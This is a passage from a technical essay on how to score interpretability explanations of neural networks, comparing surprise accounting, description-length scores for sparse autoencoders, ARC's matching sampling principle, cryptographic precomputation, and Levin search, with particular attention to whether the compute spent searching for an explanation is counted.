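The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on compact proofs but doesn't expect guarantees to be workable for large networks, mainly because of structureless noise. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* instead proposes heuristic explanations, which give a best guess assuming there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out.

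People already reason like this about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but a tenth is the natural guess if the digits behave like random ones. Anyone who discovers a pattern can revise the guess. ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation for the largest-of-K networks. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and its results are much closer to the true accuracy.

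A heuristic explanation proves nothing, so proof length can't measure its quality. ARC uses this formula:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both parts are in bits. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The surprise of the explanation is the number of things that had to "work out" for it to hold, or its number of free parameters. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we know the explanation.

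#### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight TRUE-or-FALSE inputs. The inputs feed into a top half and a bottom half. Each half has seven gates, each either AND or OR, with NOT gates on some of the connections. A final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 2^8 = 256 combinations of inputs.

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
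|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, for a total of 256 bits. Noticing that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND adds one bit to the explanation. But an OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each output then carries only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise.

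In the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other doesn't, but in later layers the NOT gates in the two halves match. Recording this pattern for 15 pairs of connections adds 15 bits. The pattern implies that corresponding signals tend to be opposites. If the other gates are random, this tendency halves at every layer. By the final gate, the correlation is −0.125, and the probability of TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.78125.

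The last pattern is that every AND gate in the top half corresponds to an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa. Recording this for seven pairs adds seven bits. We can now see that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, and "something or its opposite" is always TRUE. No surprise remains, so the total is 23 bits.

#### The missing compute

The 23 bits are the same whether someone spots the patterns immediately or a program finds them by trial and error. A program that tried every combination of 23 yes-or-no choices would go through up to 2^23, or about 8.4 million, to explain a circuit that takes only 256 runs to check. The total has no term for time, although theory does connect an explanation's length with the time needed to find it.

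The example also shows why a short explanation can be hard to find. The complete explanation depends on the pattern of NOT gates, but this pattern lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, so a program that kept only large improvements would discard it.

The total also leaves out the compute needed to use the explanation. A few bits can specify a calculation that takes a long time to run, and the running time doesn't raise the total. So a low total, unlike a compact proof's grade, doesn't mean that the explanation beats brute force under free-search accounting.

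ARC does compare the total with the optimization that produced the behaviour, which is another kind of search. Whoever built the circuit chose the top half at random, then negated it to make the bottom half and joined the two with an OR gate. That fixed 23 choices, the same as the number of bits in the explanation, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. People can use the comparison to decide when to stop searching, but the optimization it counts is the work of making the circuit rather than explaining it.

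For real networks, ARC suggests starting with an explanation that has adjustable parameters and minimising the total surprise by gradient descent, the standard method of training networks through repeated small adjustments. ARC expects that this would have to run alongside the network's own training. It could take considerable compute, none of which would be included in the score.

### Description-length scores for SAEs

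An SAE can lower the number of active features by using more specialised ones. In the extreme case, each activation vector gets its own feature, which explains nothing. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes counting bits instead of active features.

Their score imagines sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits a code for each token, which lists the active features and their strengths, along with the decoder that turns the codes back into activations. The decoder is also called the dictionary, since it contains one vector per feature. The description length is

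bits for the codes + bits for the dictionary

If L₀ features are active, each strength takes B bits and there are D features to choose from, then the code for one token takes at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to an SAE for the small GPT-2 model, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits for the strength of each active feature. That gives 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 activations directly at 7 bits each. The comparison slightly favors the SAE, since its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance.

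They also consider a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and give its code length as 13,993 bits. Their formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits; the published figure is 7 × 1,999. With the corrected figure, the SAE still has the shortest code, but its margin over this dictionary is much smaller.

Counting bits can also favor an SAE with more active features. Suppose two independent features, A and B, are each active on 10% of tokens. An SAE could have one feature for each, or it could have three features for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-feature version has fewer active features on average, 0.19 instead of 0.20 per token, but takes 0.954 bits per token instead of 0.938. If A and B always appeared together, a single combined feature would take half as many bits as two separate ones.

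#### The dictionary

Ayonrinde and colleagues include the dictionary in their definition but leave it out of these calculations. The bits for the codes grow with the number of tokens while the dictionary stays the same size, so with enough data the dictionary is a very small part of the total.

The GPT-2 dictionary has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers. If we assume 7 bits for each, as for the codes, the dictionary takes 134 million bits. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending the activations directly, so the total saving exceeds the size of the dictionary after about 34,000 tokens. Over a billion tokens, the dictionary adds about 0.13 bits per token.

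Leaving out the dictionary is riskier when it can grow with the data. If it had one entry for each token in a dataset of a million tokens, a code would take only about 27 bits, far fewer than the SAE's 1,405. Including the dictionary adds 5,376 bits per token, which makes this worse than having no SAE. Another safeguard from Ayonrinde and colleagues, for small datasets, is to measure the reconstruction error on data the SAE hasn't seen, where a dictionary of memorised activations would do badly.

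In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use a score that does include the dictionary's bits, spread over the N tokens it is used for, along with bits for the code and the remaining error. They used it to compare ordinary SAEs with versions that group several directions into one feature. On an image model's activations, the grouped versions gave shorter descriptions, and features typically had two to four dimensions.

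Dividing the dictionary's size by N follows the same logic as S/N in amortized accounting, but it leaves out the compute spent finding the dictionary. By the 12dm formula, training the GPT-2 SAE takes about 2.3 × 10^8 operations per token. Training on a billion tokens therefore takes a thousand times as much compute as training on a million, but the dictionary is 134 million bits either way.

#### The rejected SAEs

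Using description length to choose an SAE adds to the search. To test their method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs with different widths and numbers of active features. They trained them all to about the same reconstruction error, usually with more than a thousand passes through the data. They then worked out how coarsely they could round the feature strengths without adding much error (to about 5 bits each) and chose the SAE with the shortest description.

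Features looked like small fragments of digits in the narrowest SAEs and like whole digits in the widest. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging for the score, though MNIST is a very simple test.

All the rejected SAEs belong in S, but the selected SAE's score doesn't depend on how many were rejected. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that training so many SAEs can take a lot of compute. They suggest adding description length to the training objective, which might make one training run enough.

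#### Short codes and short computations

A short code doesn't reduce use compute either. Getting the 1,405 bits for a token requires running GPT-2 up to the layer in question and then running the SAE's encoder, which takes another 3.8 × 10^7 operations. For someone who wants to know the network's output on one particular input, this is more work than running the network to that layer, and they still have to compute the output.

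*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) discusses what kind of description people should try to shorten. SAEs shorten the description of activations. The paper's own method splits a network's weights into components and is meant to give a short description of those that matter on a given input. The paper acknowledges that this description is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation itself.

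Gross made a similar distinction in his conversation with Filan. A compact proof compresses the record of running the network on all the data, rather than the network itself. A crosscoder can shorten that record even if it has far more features than the network has activations in a layer, provided that only a few features are active on each input. An explanation can therefore take more bits to write down than the network does and still need fewer operations than brute force.

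## What goes wrong if the search is free, and if it is charged in full?

If the search compute S isn't counted, a stored record of brute-force results qualifies as an explanation. Anyone can run the network on every input beforehand, save the outputs and answer later questions by looking them up. The use compute u is then close to zero, so the record ranks above any real analysis of the network's structure.

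### An explanation that states the answer

ARC ran into this problem with its matching sampling principle (MSP), a conjecture that a mechanistic estimator with suitable advice can do at least as well as random sampling at equal compute. A mechanistic estimator works out a network's average output from its weights, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble the ones it has tried. Suppose the known structure suggests an average of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried, out of 2^n possible inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n, because the results so far don't change its estimate of 0 for the other inputs.

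In ARC's first statement of the principle, M_θ is a network with weights θ, x is a random input, π is the explanation and G is the estimator. For every type of network there should be a G, and for every θ a π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

running time of G ≤ constant × (time to run M_θ once) / ε²

(G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var_x[M_θ(x)]

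Here E_x is the average over inputs and Var_x is the variance. The limits on G's running time and squared error both come from plain sampling. With ε = 0.01, G can run for roughly as long as 10,000 runs take, and its squared error can't exceed what 10,000 random runs would give on average.

One of ARC's examples shows how π is supposed to help. A logic circuit has 100 TRUE-or-FALSE inputs and outputs TRUE 49% of the time, but only the first ten inputs affect the output. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%. If π includes the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter, G can run all 1,024 combinations of the first ten and get the exact answer.

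But π could also just contain the answer, 49%. Finding that number by exhaustive analysis takes 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 runs, and the MSP counts none of them. The limit on the length of π doesn't prevent this, because a single number always fits.

ARC's mainline statement therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. Someone fixes π first and then draws c at random, and G has to estimate the average output for that c:

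E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

The limits on running time and on the length of π stay the same, and G still has to be mechanistic.

A stored number now answers only one of many possible questions, and the length limit prevents π from listing all the answers. If c has n bits and each answer takes a bits, the full table takes a × 2^n bits. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 1.6 × 10^10 bits, so a π of the same length has room for a billion 16-bit answers, which is enough for a 29-bit context. With a 100-bit context, a billion answers cover fewer than one context in 10^21, and G has to estimate nearly all the answers some other way. Allowing a longer π makes little difference, since each extra bit of context doubles the table.

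ARC also has a practical reason to limit the length of π. It hopes to learn π alongside θ, and a long π would slow the learning down. The contexts are random rather than the hardest possible because c could encode an arbitrary program. G would then have to analyse that program without help, since π can't depend on c.

The counting argument works only if the answers don't compress well. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, suppose the question is how often the network is right for a given c, where c is the first two numbers and x is the other two. At the average accuracy of 99.92%, a network gets about 13,400 of its 16.8 million inputs wrong. Listing these exceptions at 24 bits each takes about 322,000 bits, while the 8,320 weights take 266,000 bits at 32 bits each. The list is therefore about as long as the network and answers every question exactly, although compiling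 it required an exhaustive check. Only the requirement that G be mechanistic could exclude the list, and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". On larger tasks, the list becomes too long. With ten numbers instead of four, an error rate of one in a million would still leave about 10^12 exceptions.

The trick is harder to use with compact proofs. Someone who has run the exhaustive check can write "99.92%" into a proof, but verifying that figure requires running the whole check again. Free search still helps when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the two prime factors of a large number can take an enormous amount of compute, while checking them takes one multiplication.

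### Precomputed tables in cryptography

Cryptographers have a similar problem when they define how hard a cipher is to break. By the usual definition, a cipher has b-bit security if no algorithm can break it with high probability in time 2^b or less. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, point out that this definition counts the time needed to run an attack but not the time needed to find it. For example, the widely used cipher AES-128 has 2^128 possible keys, and a table could list the encryption of one fixed message under every key. An attacker with this table would need only one lookup, and the definition would not count the 2^128 encryptions needed to build the table.

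Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway, whose version of the definition became standard, counted only running time in 1994 but later added the length of the attack program. This rules out the full table, much as ARC's length limit does, but it doesn't rule out a compressed one. Martin Hellman had already described how to make one in 1980:

1. Encrypt a fixed message under some key, use the result as the next key, and repeat this 2^43 times. Store only the two ends of the chain.
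2. Do the same from 2^43 starting keys. The table now covers about 2^86 keys with 2^43 entries.
3. Build 2^43 such tables, each with a slightly different rule for getting the next key, so that together they cover most of the 2^128 keys.

An attacker who sees the fixed message encrypted under an unknown key continues the chain from that ciphertext until it reaches a stored end. The attacker then recomputes that chain from its start until it reaches the unknown key.

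Running this attack takes about 2^86 steps, but filling the tables takes about 2^128. It is still a brute-force attack, carried out in advance and stored compactly. The gap is even larger for NIST P-256, a standard elliptic curve for public-key cryptography. The usual attack on it takes about 2^128 steps, while Bernstein and Lange describe one that takes about 2^86 after a precomputation of about 2^170. Their attack poses no danger, yet the definition implies that the curve has lost 42 bits of security.

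Attacking many keys doesn't justify ignoring the precomputation. Spread over 2^40 keys (about a trillion), 2^170 steps are still 2^130 per key, four times as many as the usual attack takes on each key.

Leaving precomputation out of the count can also lead people to choose the wrong system. Bernstein and Lange compare elliptic curves over two number systems, one with 2^210 elements and the other with 2^211. A known attack breaks curves of the first kind in 2^91 steps, so specialists consider the second kind much safer. If precomputation isn't counted, attackers can break the first kind in about 2^70 steps and the second in only slightly more, so the known attack seems irrelevant. Someone comparing explanations by u alone could make the same mistake, preferring one that took a vast search over one that is slightly slower to use but took no search.

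Bernstein and Lange recommend two changes to the definition. The first is to measure an attack by chip area multiplied by time. A stored table then adds to the total for as long as the attack runs, and Hellman's tables lose their advantage, because the area that holds them could have been trying keys instead. (Precomputation still helps attacks with a very low chance of success.)

The other change is to require a small program that prints the attack using a limited amount of compute. The program has to be small, or it could contain a copy of the attack. Its compute needs a limit too, because even a short program can fill Hellman's tables if it can run for 2^128 steps. The compute limit caps S instead of adding it to the total. ARC's "train and explain" version of the MSP has a similar cap, since finding π can't take longer than a constant multiple of the time it takes to train the network.

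### Choosing among many candidates

A free search causes trouble even if nobody stores any answers. Someone who tries enough explanations will eventually find one that fits by luck.

The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose an explanation with no merit has a probability of 2^-s of matching the test results as well as the chosen one does. If someone tries k such explanations, the probability that at least one of them does this well is at most

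k × 2^-s = 2^-(s − log₂ k)

A search through k circuits can produce about log₂(k) bits of apparent evidence by chance, so we should subtract log₂(k) from the apparent total of s bits. Suppose someone tests a million circuits on 30 yes-or-no outputs, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, and one circuit gets all 30 right. The match seems to provide 30 bits of evidence, but subtracting log₂(1,000,000), which is about 20, leaves only 10. About one such search in a thousand would find a perfect match by chance. If there are 1,000 outputs and the circuit gets them all right, about 980 bits remain and the correction hardly matters. Testing the circuit on inputs that weren't used to choose it makes the correction unnecessary.

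The k in the formula includes every candidate tried and dropped, which is another reason to publish failed runs. But the correction doesn't account for the compute used. Doubling the number of candidates roughly doubles S but adds only one bit to log₂(k), so an explanation can easily pass the corrected test after a search that used far too much compute.

Someone can also select the network itself. ARC imagines a family of networks, one for each θ, that behave like unrelated random functions. Someone has picked the network whose average output is furthest from 50%. θ has |θ| bits, so there are 2^|θ| networks to pick from and log₂(k) is |θ|. The squared distance from 50% is on the order of |θ| times its typical value. ARC calculates that if G could rely only on advice it can verify, it would need about |θ| times as long to compensate. That would hardly be feasible for a real network, so the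 MSP lets G rely on an unverified statement in π that the network is unusual.

#### Many explanations for one behaviour

Testing on fresh inputs can expose explanations that fit the earlier inputs by luck, but it can't decide between explanations that agree on every input. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is TRUE when exactly one of its two inputs is TRUE.

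The researchers ran every possible circuit within this network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two of the 56 ways to build XOR out of simpler gates. For each one, they searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate gates even when the researchers overwrote those neurons' values. This gave another 159 perfect matches, with some for each design.

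The log₂(k) formula shows that checking the outputs is a weak test here. The network has 18 connections, so there are up to 2^18 ways to keep or drop them, and trying them all requires a correction of up to 18 bits. XOR has only four input combinations, so a perfect match on the outputs provides four bits of evidence.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though Méloux and colleagues left out the densest circuits. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but neither that nor a preference for sparse circuits brought it down to one. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. These are toy networks, and nobody has counted the explanations of a language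 model.

Someone who asks only about outputs doesn't need a unique explanation. All 85 circuits produce the same outputs, so the one with the lowest u is the best choice. But two explanations can predict the same outputs and different effects from removing a neuron, and a search that tested only outputs provides no evidence about those effects.

#### Explanations that fit any network

Overwriting neurons is a stricter test, but it stops being informative if the explanation is flexible enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a version of this test in which researchers start with an algorithm that has an intermediate variable. They train an invertible function, called an alignment map, to rewrite a layer's activations so that some of the new numbers stand for that variable. To test the map, they copy those numbers from one run into another,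 convert everything back into activations, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The proof needs a few fairly mild assumptions, chiefly that a layer never gives two different inputs the same activations and that each layer can be set to produce any given output.

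The theorem only shows that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to learn one. They used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm's intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched language models with random weights on 100% of the tests, even though those models can't do the task. For a model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps, which most researchers use, came close to a perfect match only after training finished.

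These tests used held-out sentences, the usual precaution against lucky fits, but that didn't reveal the problem. What the map had learned worked on new sentences whether or not the model had learned the task. A useful control is to repeat the search on a network with random weights. If the explanation fits just as well there, the fit is no evidence of anything the network learned in training. The map's compute also belongs in u, because every question requires running the map.

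In a simpler task, one of three algorithms stayed at around 50% accuracy even with a flexible map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small. They describe the perfect map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting and don't claim that it is always learnable from limited data. But they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much.

### Charging the search in full

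One-off accounting removes the incentive to disguise brute force as an explanation, because the exhaustive analysis would count towards S. But it also makes the result depend on the explanation's history.

ACDC found a circuit of 68 connections in GPT-2 Small. A gradient method that returned the same 68 connections would have used about a ten-thousandth of ACDC's search compute, and someone who copied the list from a publication would have used none. All three would have the same circuit, with the same u and the same accuracy, but very different scores.

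Two teams using the same method on the same network can also need very different numbers of attempts because of luck. If each attempt succeeds independently with a small probability p, the average number of attempts is 1/p. One team in twenty will succeed within about 0.05/p attempts, and one in twenty will need more than 3/p, about sixty times as many.

Counting all the search compute can also make a good method look bad. Bernstein (2015), in *Break a dozen secret keys, get a million more for free*, criticises people who assume that breaking many keys together takes as much compute per key as breaking one alone. Breaking one 160-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 2^80 steps, but breaking a million of them takes about 2^90 in total, or 2^70 each.

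Bernstein also discusses a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1993 for factoring large numbers. Let L be a quantity that grows with the size of the number. The standard method takes about L^1.90 operations, while Coppersmith's takes L^2.01 for a precomputation that works for any number of about that size, then L^1.64 for each number. If the whole precomputation is counted against one number, Coppersmith's method takes more operations than the standard one. If it is spread over L^0.5 numbers, the precomputation becomes negligible and Coppersmith's method takes fewer. These figures treat every memory access as one operation, however large the memory. Bernstein reports that in a more realistic model, factoring many numbers together is still more efficient, but Coppersmith's reusable precomputation no longer makes sense.

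People who object to counting the search at all can point to how we measure the running time of algorithms. The schoolbook method multiplies two n × n matrices with n³ multiplications of numbers, and the method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes about n^2.81. Nobody adds the work of discovering Strassen's method to its running time.

However, Strassen's method works for every pair of matrices, while an SAE or a circuit describes one network. A closer comparison is splitting one matrix into two triangular ones, which makes equations involving it quicker to solve. For an n × n matrix, the split takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and solving each set of equations then takes about 2n². Anyone planning such a calculation counts both, because a new matrix needs a new split. Training an SAE is like the split in this respect. Gross and colleagues' mathematical argument about the largest-of-K networks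 is more like Strassen's method, since it holds for any weights.

### Charging the method instead

One way to remove luck from the comparison is to define S as the expected compute of a search procedure on a fresh network, rather than the compute one team happened to use. Two teams that use the same procedure then get the same S, however many attempts each needed. This definition also stops people from storing answers in the procedure, because a procedure could include ready-made explanations of well-known networks, but not of a network trained after the procedure is fixed. The MSP's random contexts likewise stop people from storing answers in π.

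The procedure needs a point at which it gives up, because a network with no explanation to find would otherwise make the expected compute infinite. Let S̄ be the average compute spent on a network before the procedure succeeds or gives up, and q the fraction of networks on which it succeeds. If someone has N questions about each network and falls back on brute force after a failure, the average total per network is

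S̄ + qNu + (1 − q)Nb

Brute force alone takes Nb, so the procedure saves compute if

S̄ < qN(b − u)

When q = 1, this is the amortized rule with S̄ in place of S. If S̄ is eight times b and u is negligible, a procedure that always succeeds breaks even after eight questions, and one that succeeds on half of the networks breaks even after sixteen. A reader can't calculate the break-even point from published successes alone, because they don't determine q.

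S̄ is a property of the procedure, not of any explanation it finds. Two procedures can produce the same circuit and have very different values of S̄. S̄ helps someone decide whether to run the procedure on the next network. Someone who already has an explanation needs to know its u, its accuracy, and whether it passes tests that were not used to select it.

S̄ also depends on which fresh networks the average includes. Gross and colleagues have already done their search, so they only have to run the proof program on a new largest-of-four network trained from a different random starting point. They would have to start the search again if the network did something else. S̄ for the same procedure could therefore be almost zero or as large as the original search.

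This definition still doesn't count the compute spent developing the procedure. When a language model labels features, S̄ includes the calls to that model but not its training, so a company could spend any amount of compute training a model to explain networks, and none of that training compute would count towards S̄. This is less serious than leaving out the search for a single explanation, because the model has to succeed on networks it has never encountered, and memorised answers won't help it do that. It also resembles Strassen's case if people use the model on many networks.

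The hardest cases are the largest networks, which developers usually train only once. Measuring S̄ for Gemma 2 27B would require training several versions and running the whole search on each. In practice, people would have to measure S̄ and q on smaller networks and extrapolate, and an error in the extrapolation could easily exceed any difference between two search procedures.

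## Does a short description already account for the search?

Description length is easier to measure than search compute, and it arguably makes a separate count of the search unnecessary. There are fewer short descriptions than long ones, so a search that tries the shortest first reaches a short explanation sooner than a long one. Scoring an explanation by its length in bits would then already penalise a long search.

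### Levin's measure

The computer scientist Leonid Levin worked out the connection in the 1970s. Suppose an explanation is a program of L bits that takes t steps to run. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so running each of them for t steps takes 2^L × t steps. But a searcher doesn't know t in advance, and running programs to completion one after another fails at the first one that never stops. Levin's universal search works in rounds instead:

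1. In round i, run every program of length l ≤ i for 2^(i − l) steps, so that each extra bit halves a program's share of the time. Check any output.
2. If no output passes the check, start round i + 1.

The programs have to be in a language where no program is the beginning of another. The shares 2^-l then add up to at most 1, so round i takes at most 2^i steps. The program we want finishes as soon as 2^(i − L) is at least t, which happens in round L + log₂ t, rounded up. All the rounds up to that point add up to less than twice the last one's limit, so

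search time < 4 × 2^L × t

log₂(search time) < L + log₂ t + 2

*Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines Levin's measure of an object, Kt, as the smallest value of L + log₂ t among all programs that output the object, where L is the program's length in bits and t is its running time. Kt is therefore the logarithm of a search time, to within a couple of bits.

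If a 20-bit explanation runs for t = 2^20 steps, or about a million, then L + log₂ t is 40 and the search takes around 2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 steps. At one operation per step, an H100 chip running at half its peak speed needs a few milliseconds. Finding a 100-bit explanation with the same running time takes around 2^120 ≈ 1.3 × 10^36 steps, over 600 billion times the compute used to train Gemma 2 27B.

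These figures leave out the steps spent checking candidates. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* points out that universal search is effective only if solutions are quick to check. If each check takes v steps, the search takes around 2^L × (t + v) steps. With an exhaustive check of 2^40 steps per candidate, finding the 20-bit explanation would take about 2^60 steps, a million times as many as one exhaustive analysis.

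### Long explanations that are quick to find

The formula describes a blind search, which learns nothing from a failed candidate. Hardly anyone looks for explanations that way.

The dictionary of the GPT-2 SAE takes 134 million bits, so a blind search would have up to 2^134,000,000 candidates. Training that SAE on a billion tokens, including running GPT-2, takes about 5 × 10^17 operations, or 2^59. With the same compute, a blind search could cover explanations of at most 59 bits, even at one operation per candidate. Gradient descent does so much better because each step computes which way to adjust each of the dictionary's 19.2 million numbers.

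Circuit searches also avoid testing most of the possible combinations. There are about 10^210 ways to choose 68 connections out of 32,000, so specifying the circuit that ACDC found in GPT-2 Small takes about 700 bits. But ACDC tested the connections one at a time, so it ran at most 32,000 tests per threshold.

The SAE's dictionary would probably still be long if it were written more efficiently than at 7 bits per number. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much more efficient way to write down trained networks, and that method still needs about one bit per weight for language models trained on 20 tokens per weight. At that rate, a model with 100 million weights and 2 billion training tokens takes around 10^8 bits to describe, and training it takes 1.2 × 10^18 operations, or about 2^60.

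### Short explanations that nobody can find

Guidance of this kind isn't always available. Suppose a network's weights contain a 2,048-bit number M, the product of two 1,024-bit primes. The network takes a number x, greater than 1 and at most 1,024 bits long, and outputs TRUE if x divides M. Only the two primes make it output TRUE, and random sampling has practically no chance of finding either.

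The primes are a short explanation of this network. The explanation takes only 1,024 bits, because one prime is enough: dividing M by it gives the other. Anyone can check the explanation with one multiplication and two quick primality tests. Answering a question such as "does the network output TRUE for any x between A and B?" then takes only a few comparisons.

Finding the primes means factoring M. By the usual estimate, that takes about 2^112 operations on ordinary computers, a few billion times the training compute of Gemma 2 27B. (Nobody has proved that a faster method doesn't exist, and a large quantum computer would need far fewer steps.)

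A cleverer explanation wouldn't avoid the problem. Someone who could answer questions about ranges with little compute could ask whether M has a factor in the lower half of the possible values, then keep halving the range. About 1,024 questions would lead to one of the primes. If each answer took u operations, this would factor M in about 1,024u operations, so either u is enormous or somebody has already factored M.

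The person who built the network chose the primes and multiplied them, so they have the same 1,024 bits without any search. Someone could hide far more than a pair of primes by obfuscating the weights.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use the same asymmetry in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. It is easy to predict the product of two primes after seeing the primes, but hard to predict the primes after seeing the product. Their experiment used rule 30, a row of on-or-off cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and its two neighbours'. Researchers believe rule 30 is hard to run backwards. A language model learned to predict the result of eight steps as well as theoretically possible. When it had to predict the starting row from the result, its error stayed above the theoretical minimum.

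### Descriptions that postpone the work

If running time doesn't matter, the two primes need almost no description once M is given, because a very short program that divides M by every smaller number will eventually print them. Trained networks also have short descriptions that are slow to run.

The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview uses the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Because AlphaZero had no training data, a program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, plus a random seed, is enough to reproduce its weights. The program is short, but running it means repeating the training, which Finzi and colleagues put at thousands of hours on Google's AI chips.

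Theorists have long measured program size and running time separately. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) contrasts sophistication, the size of a program that models an object's structure, with logical depth, the time such a program takes to run. AlphaZero's weights have a short description but, as far as anyone knows, a large logical depth.

An SAE can be described in the same way to someone who already has the network and the training text. The table assumes a training script of 100,000 bits, about 12 kilobytes:

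| Description of the GPT-2 SAE's dictionary | Bits | Operations to unpack | L + log₂ t |
|---|---|---|---|
| All its numbers, written out | 134 million | about 2^27 | 134 million |
| Training script and seed | 100,000 | about 2^59 | 100,059 |

The second description, a script, is over a thousand times shorter but produces the same SAE. SAE description-length scores that count the dictionary's bits would therefore need a rule against such scripts. The compute for running the script belongs in S if the recipient runs it once, and in u if they must rerun it for every question.

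Levin's measure counts only the logarithm of the running time, so all the compute used in training adds just 59 bits. Training for a thousand times longer would add about ten more. The measure also implies a search of 2^100,059 steps, which is far too high an estimate because the researchers didn't find their script by trying random programs.

#### Sending a network without its weights

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) turned the idea into a practical measure called prequential coding. Suppose Alice has 60,000 images of handwritten digits with their labels, and Bob has only the images. Alice sends the first few labels without using a network. Both then train the same network on those labels, with the same script and seed, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next batch. A label that the network gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so good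 predictions make the message short. They retrain on all the labels sent so far before each new batch.

By the end, Bob has all the labels and can produce exactly the same trained network as Alice, though she never sent any weights. The whole message took 4,100 bits, compared with 199,000 for sending the labels without a network. Sending the weights of a comparable network as ordinary 32-bit numbers would have taken over 8.6 million bits.

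Bob has to repeat all of Alice's training. If each round uses twice as many labels as the one before, and compute grows in proportion to the number of labels, retraining from scratch each time takes about twice the compute of the last round in total. Blier and Ollivier also tried several networks and settings and reported the shortest message. Telling Bob which settings to use takes only a few bits, however many Alice tried and rejected.

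They suggested estimating the information in the network itself by taking the length of the message and subtracting the length needed to send the same labels if Bob already had the trained network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives this estimate a firmer basis by proving that a closely related quantity is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. That description length is relative to the distribution of weights that the training algorithm tends to produce, so it again assumes that the recipient can run the algorithm.

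#### Shorter messages, longer searches

In Qiu and colleagues' method, a student network generates its own candidate training examples, and a teacher network trained on real data picks which one to use. The message records only the number of the chosen example. The recipient needs no real data, because it regenerates that example and trains the student on it. This takes about as much compute as ordinary training.

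The sender does much more work. If the teacher's predictions differ from the student's by k bits on a batch (a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the sender has to go through about 2^k proposals. The sender can also split the batch into blocks and encode them separately, but every block adds some overhead. For k = 100, Qiu and colleagues' formula gives these limits on the average message:

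| How the sender encodes the batch | Message | Proposals to generate |
|---|---|---|
| In one piece | up to 119 bits | about 10^30 |
| In ten blocks of 10 bits each | up to 221 bits | about 10^4 |

Here the shorter description takes about 10^26 times as much search, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument from description length. Qiu and colleagues avoid this search because they only want the message's length, which they can calculate without producing the message. The calculation takes about 2.3 times the compute of ordinary training.

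#### A time limit on unpacking

Time-bounded description length, K^t, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object within t steps. For the GPT-2 SAE, a limit of 10^18 operations allows the training script, so 100,000 bits are enough. A limit of 10^12 rules the script out. The length then returns to 134 million bits, unless someone finds a description of intermediate length that runs within the limit. The extra bits reflect the training compute that the script's length didn't count.

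But the limit doesn't apply to the search. The written-out dictionary unpacks quickly whether someone trained one SAE or a thousand to get it. In the factoring example, too, a program that prints one of the primes satisfies almost any time limit.

### Two proposals from 2026

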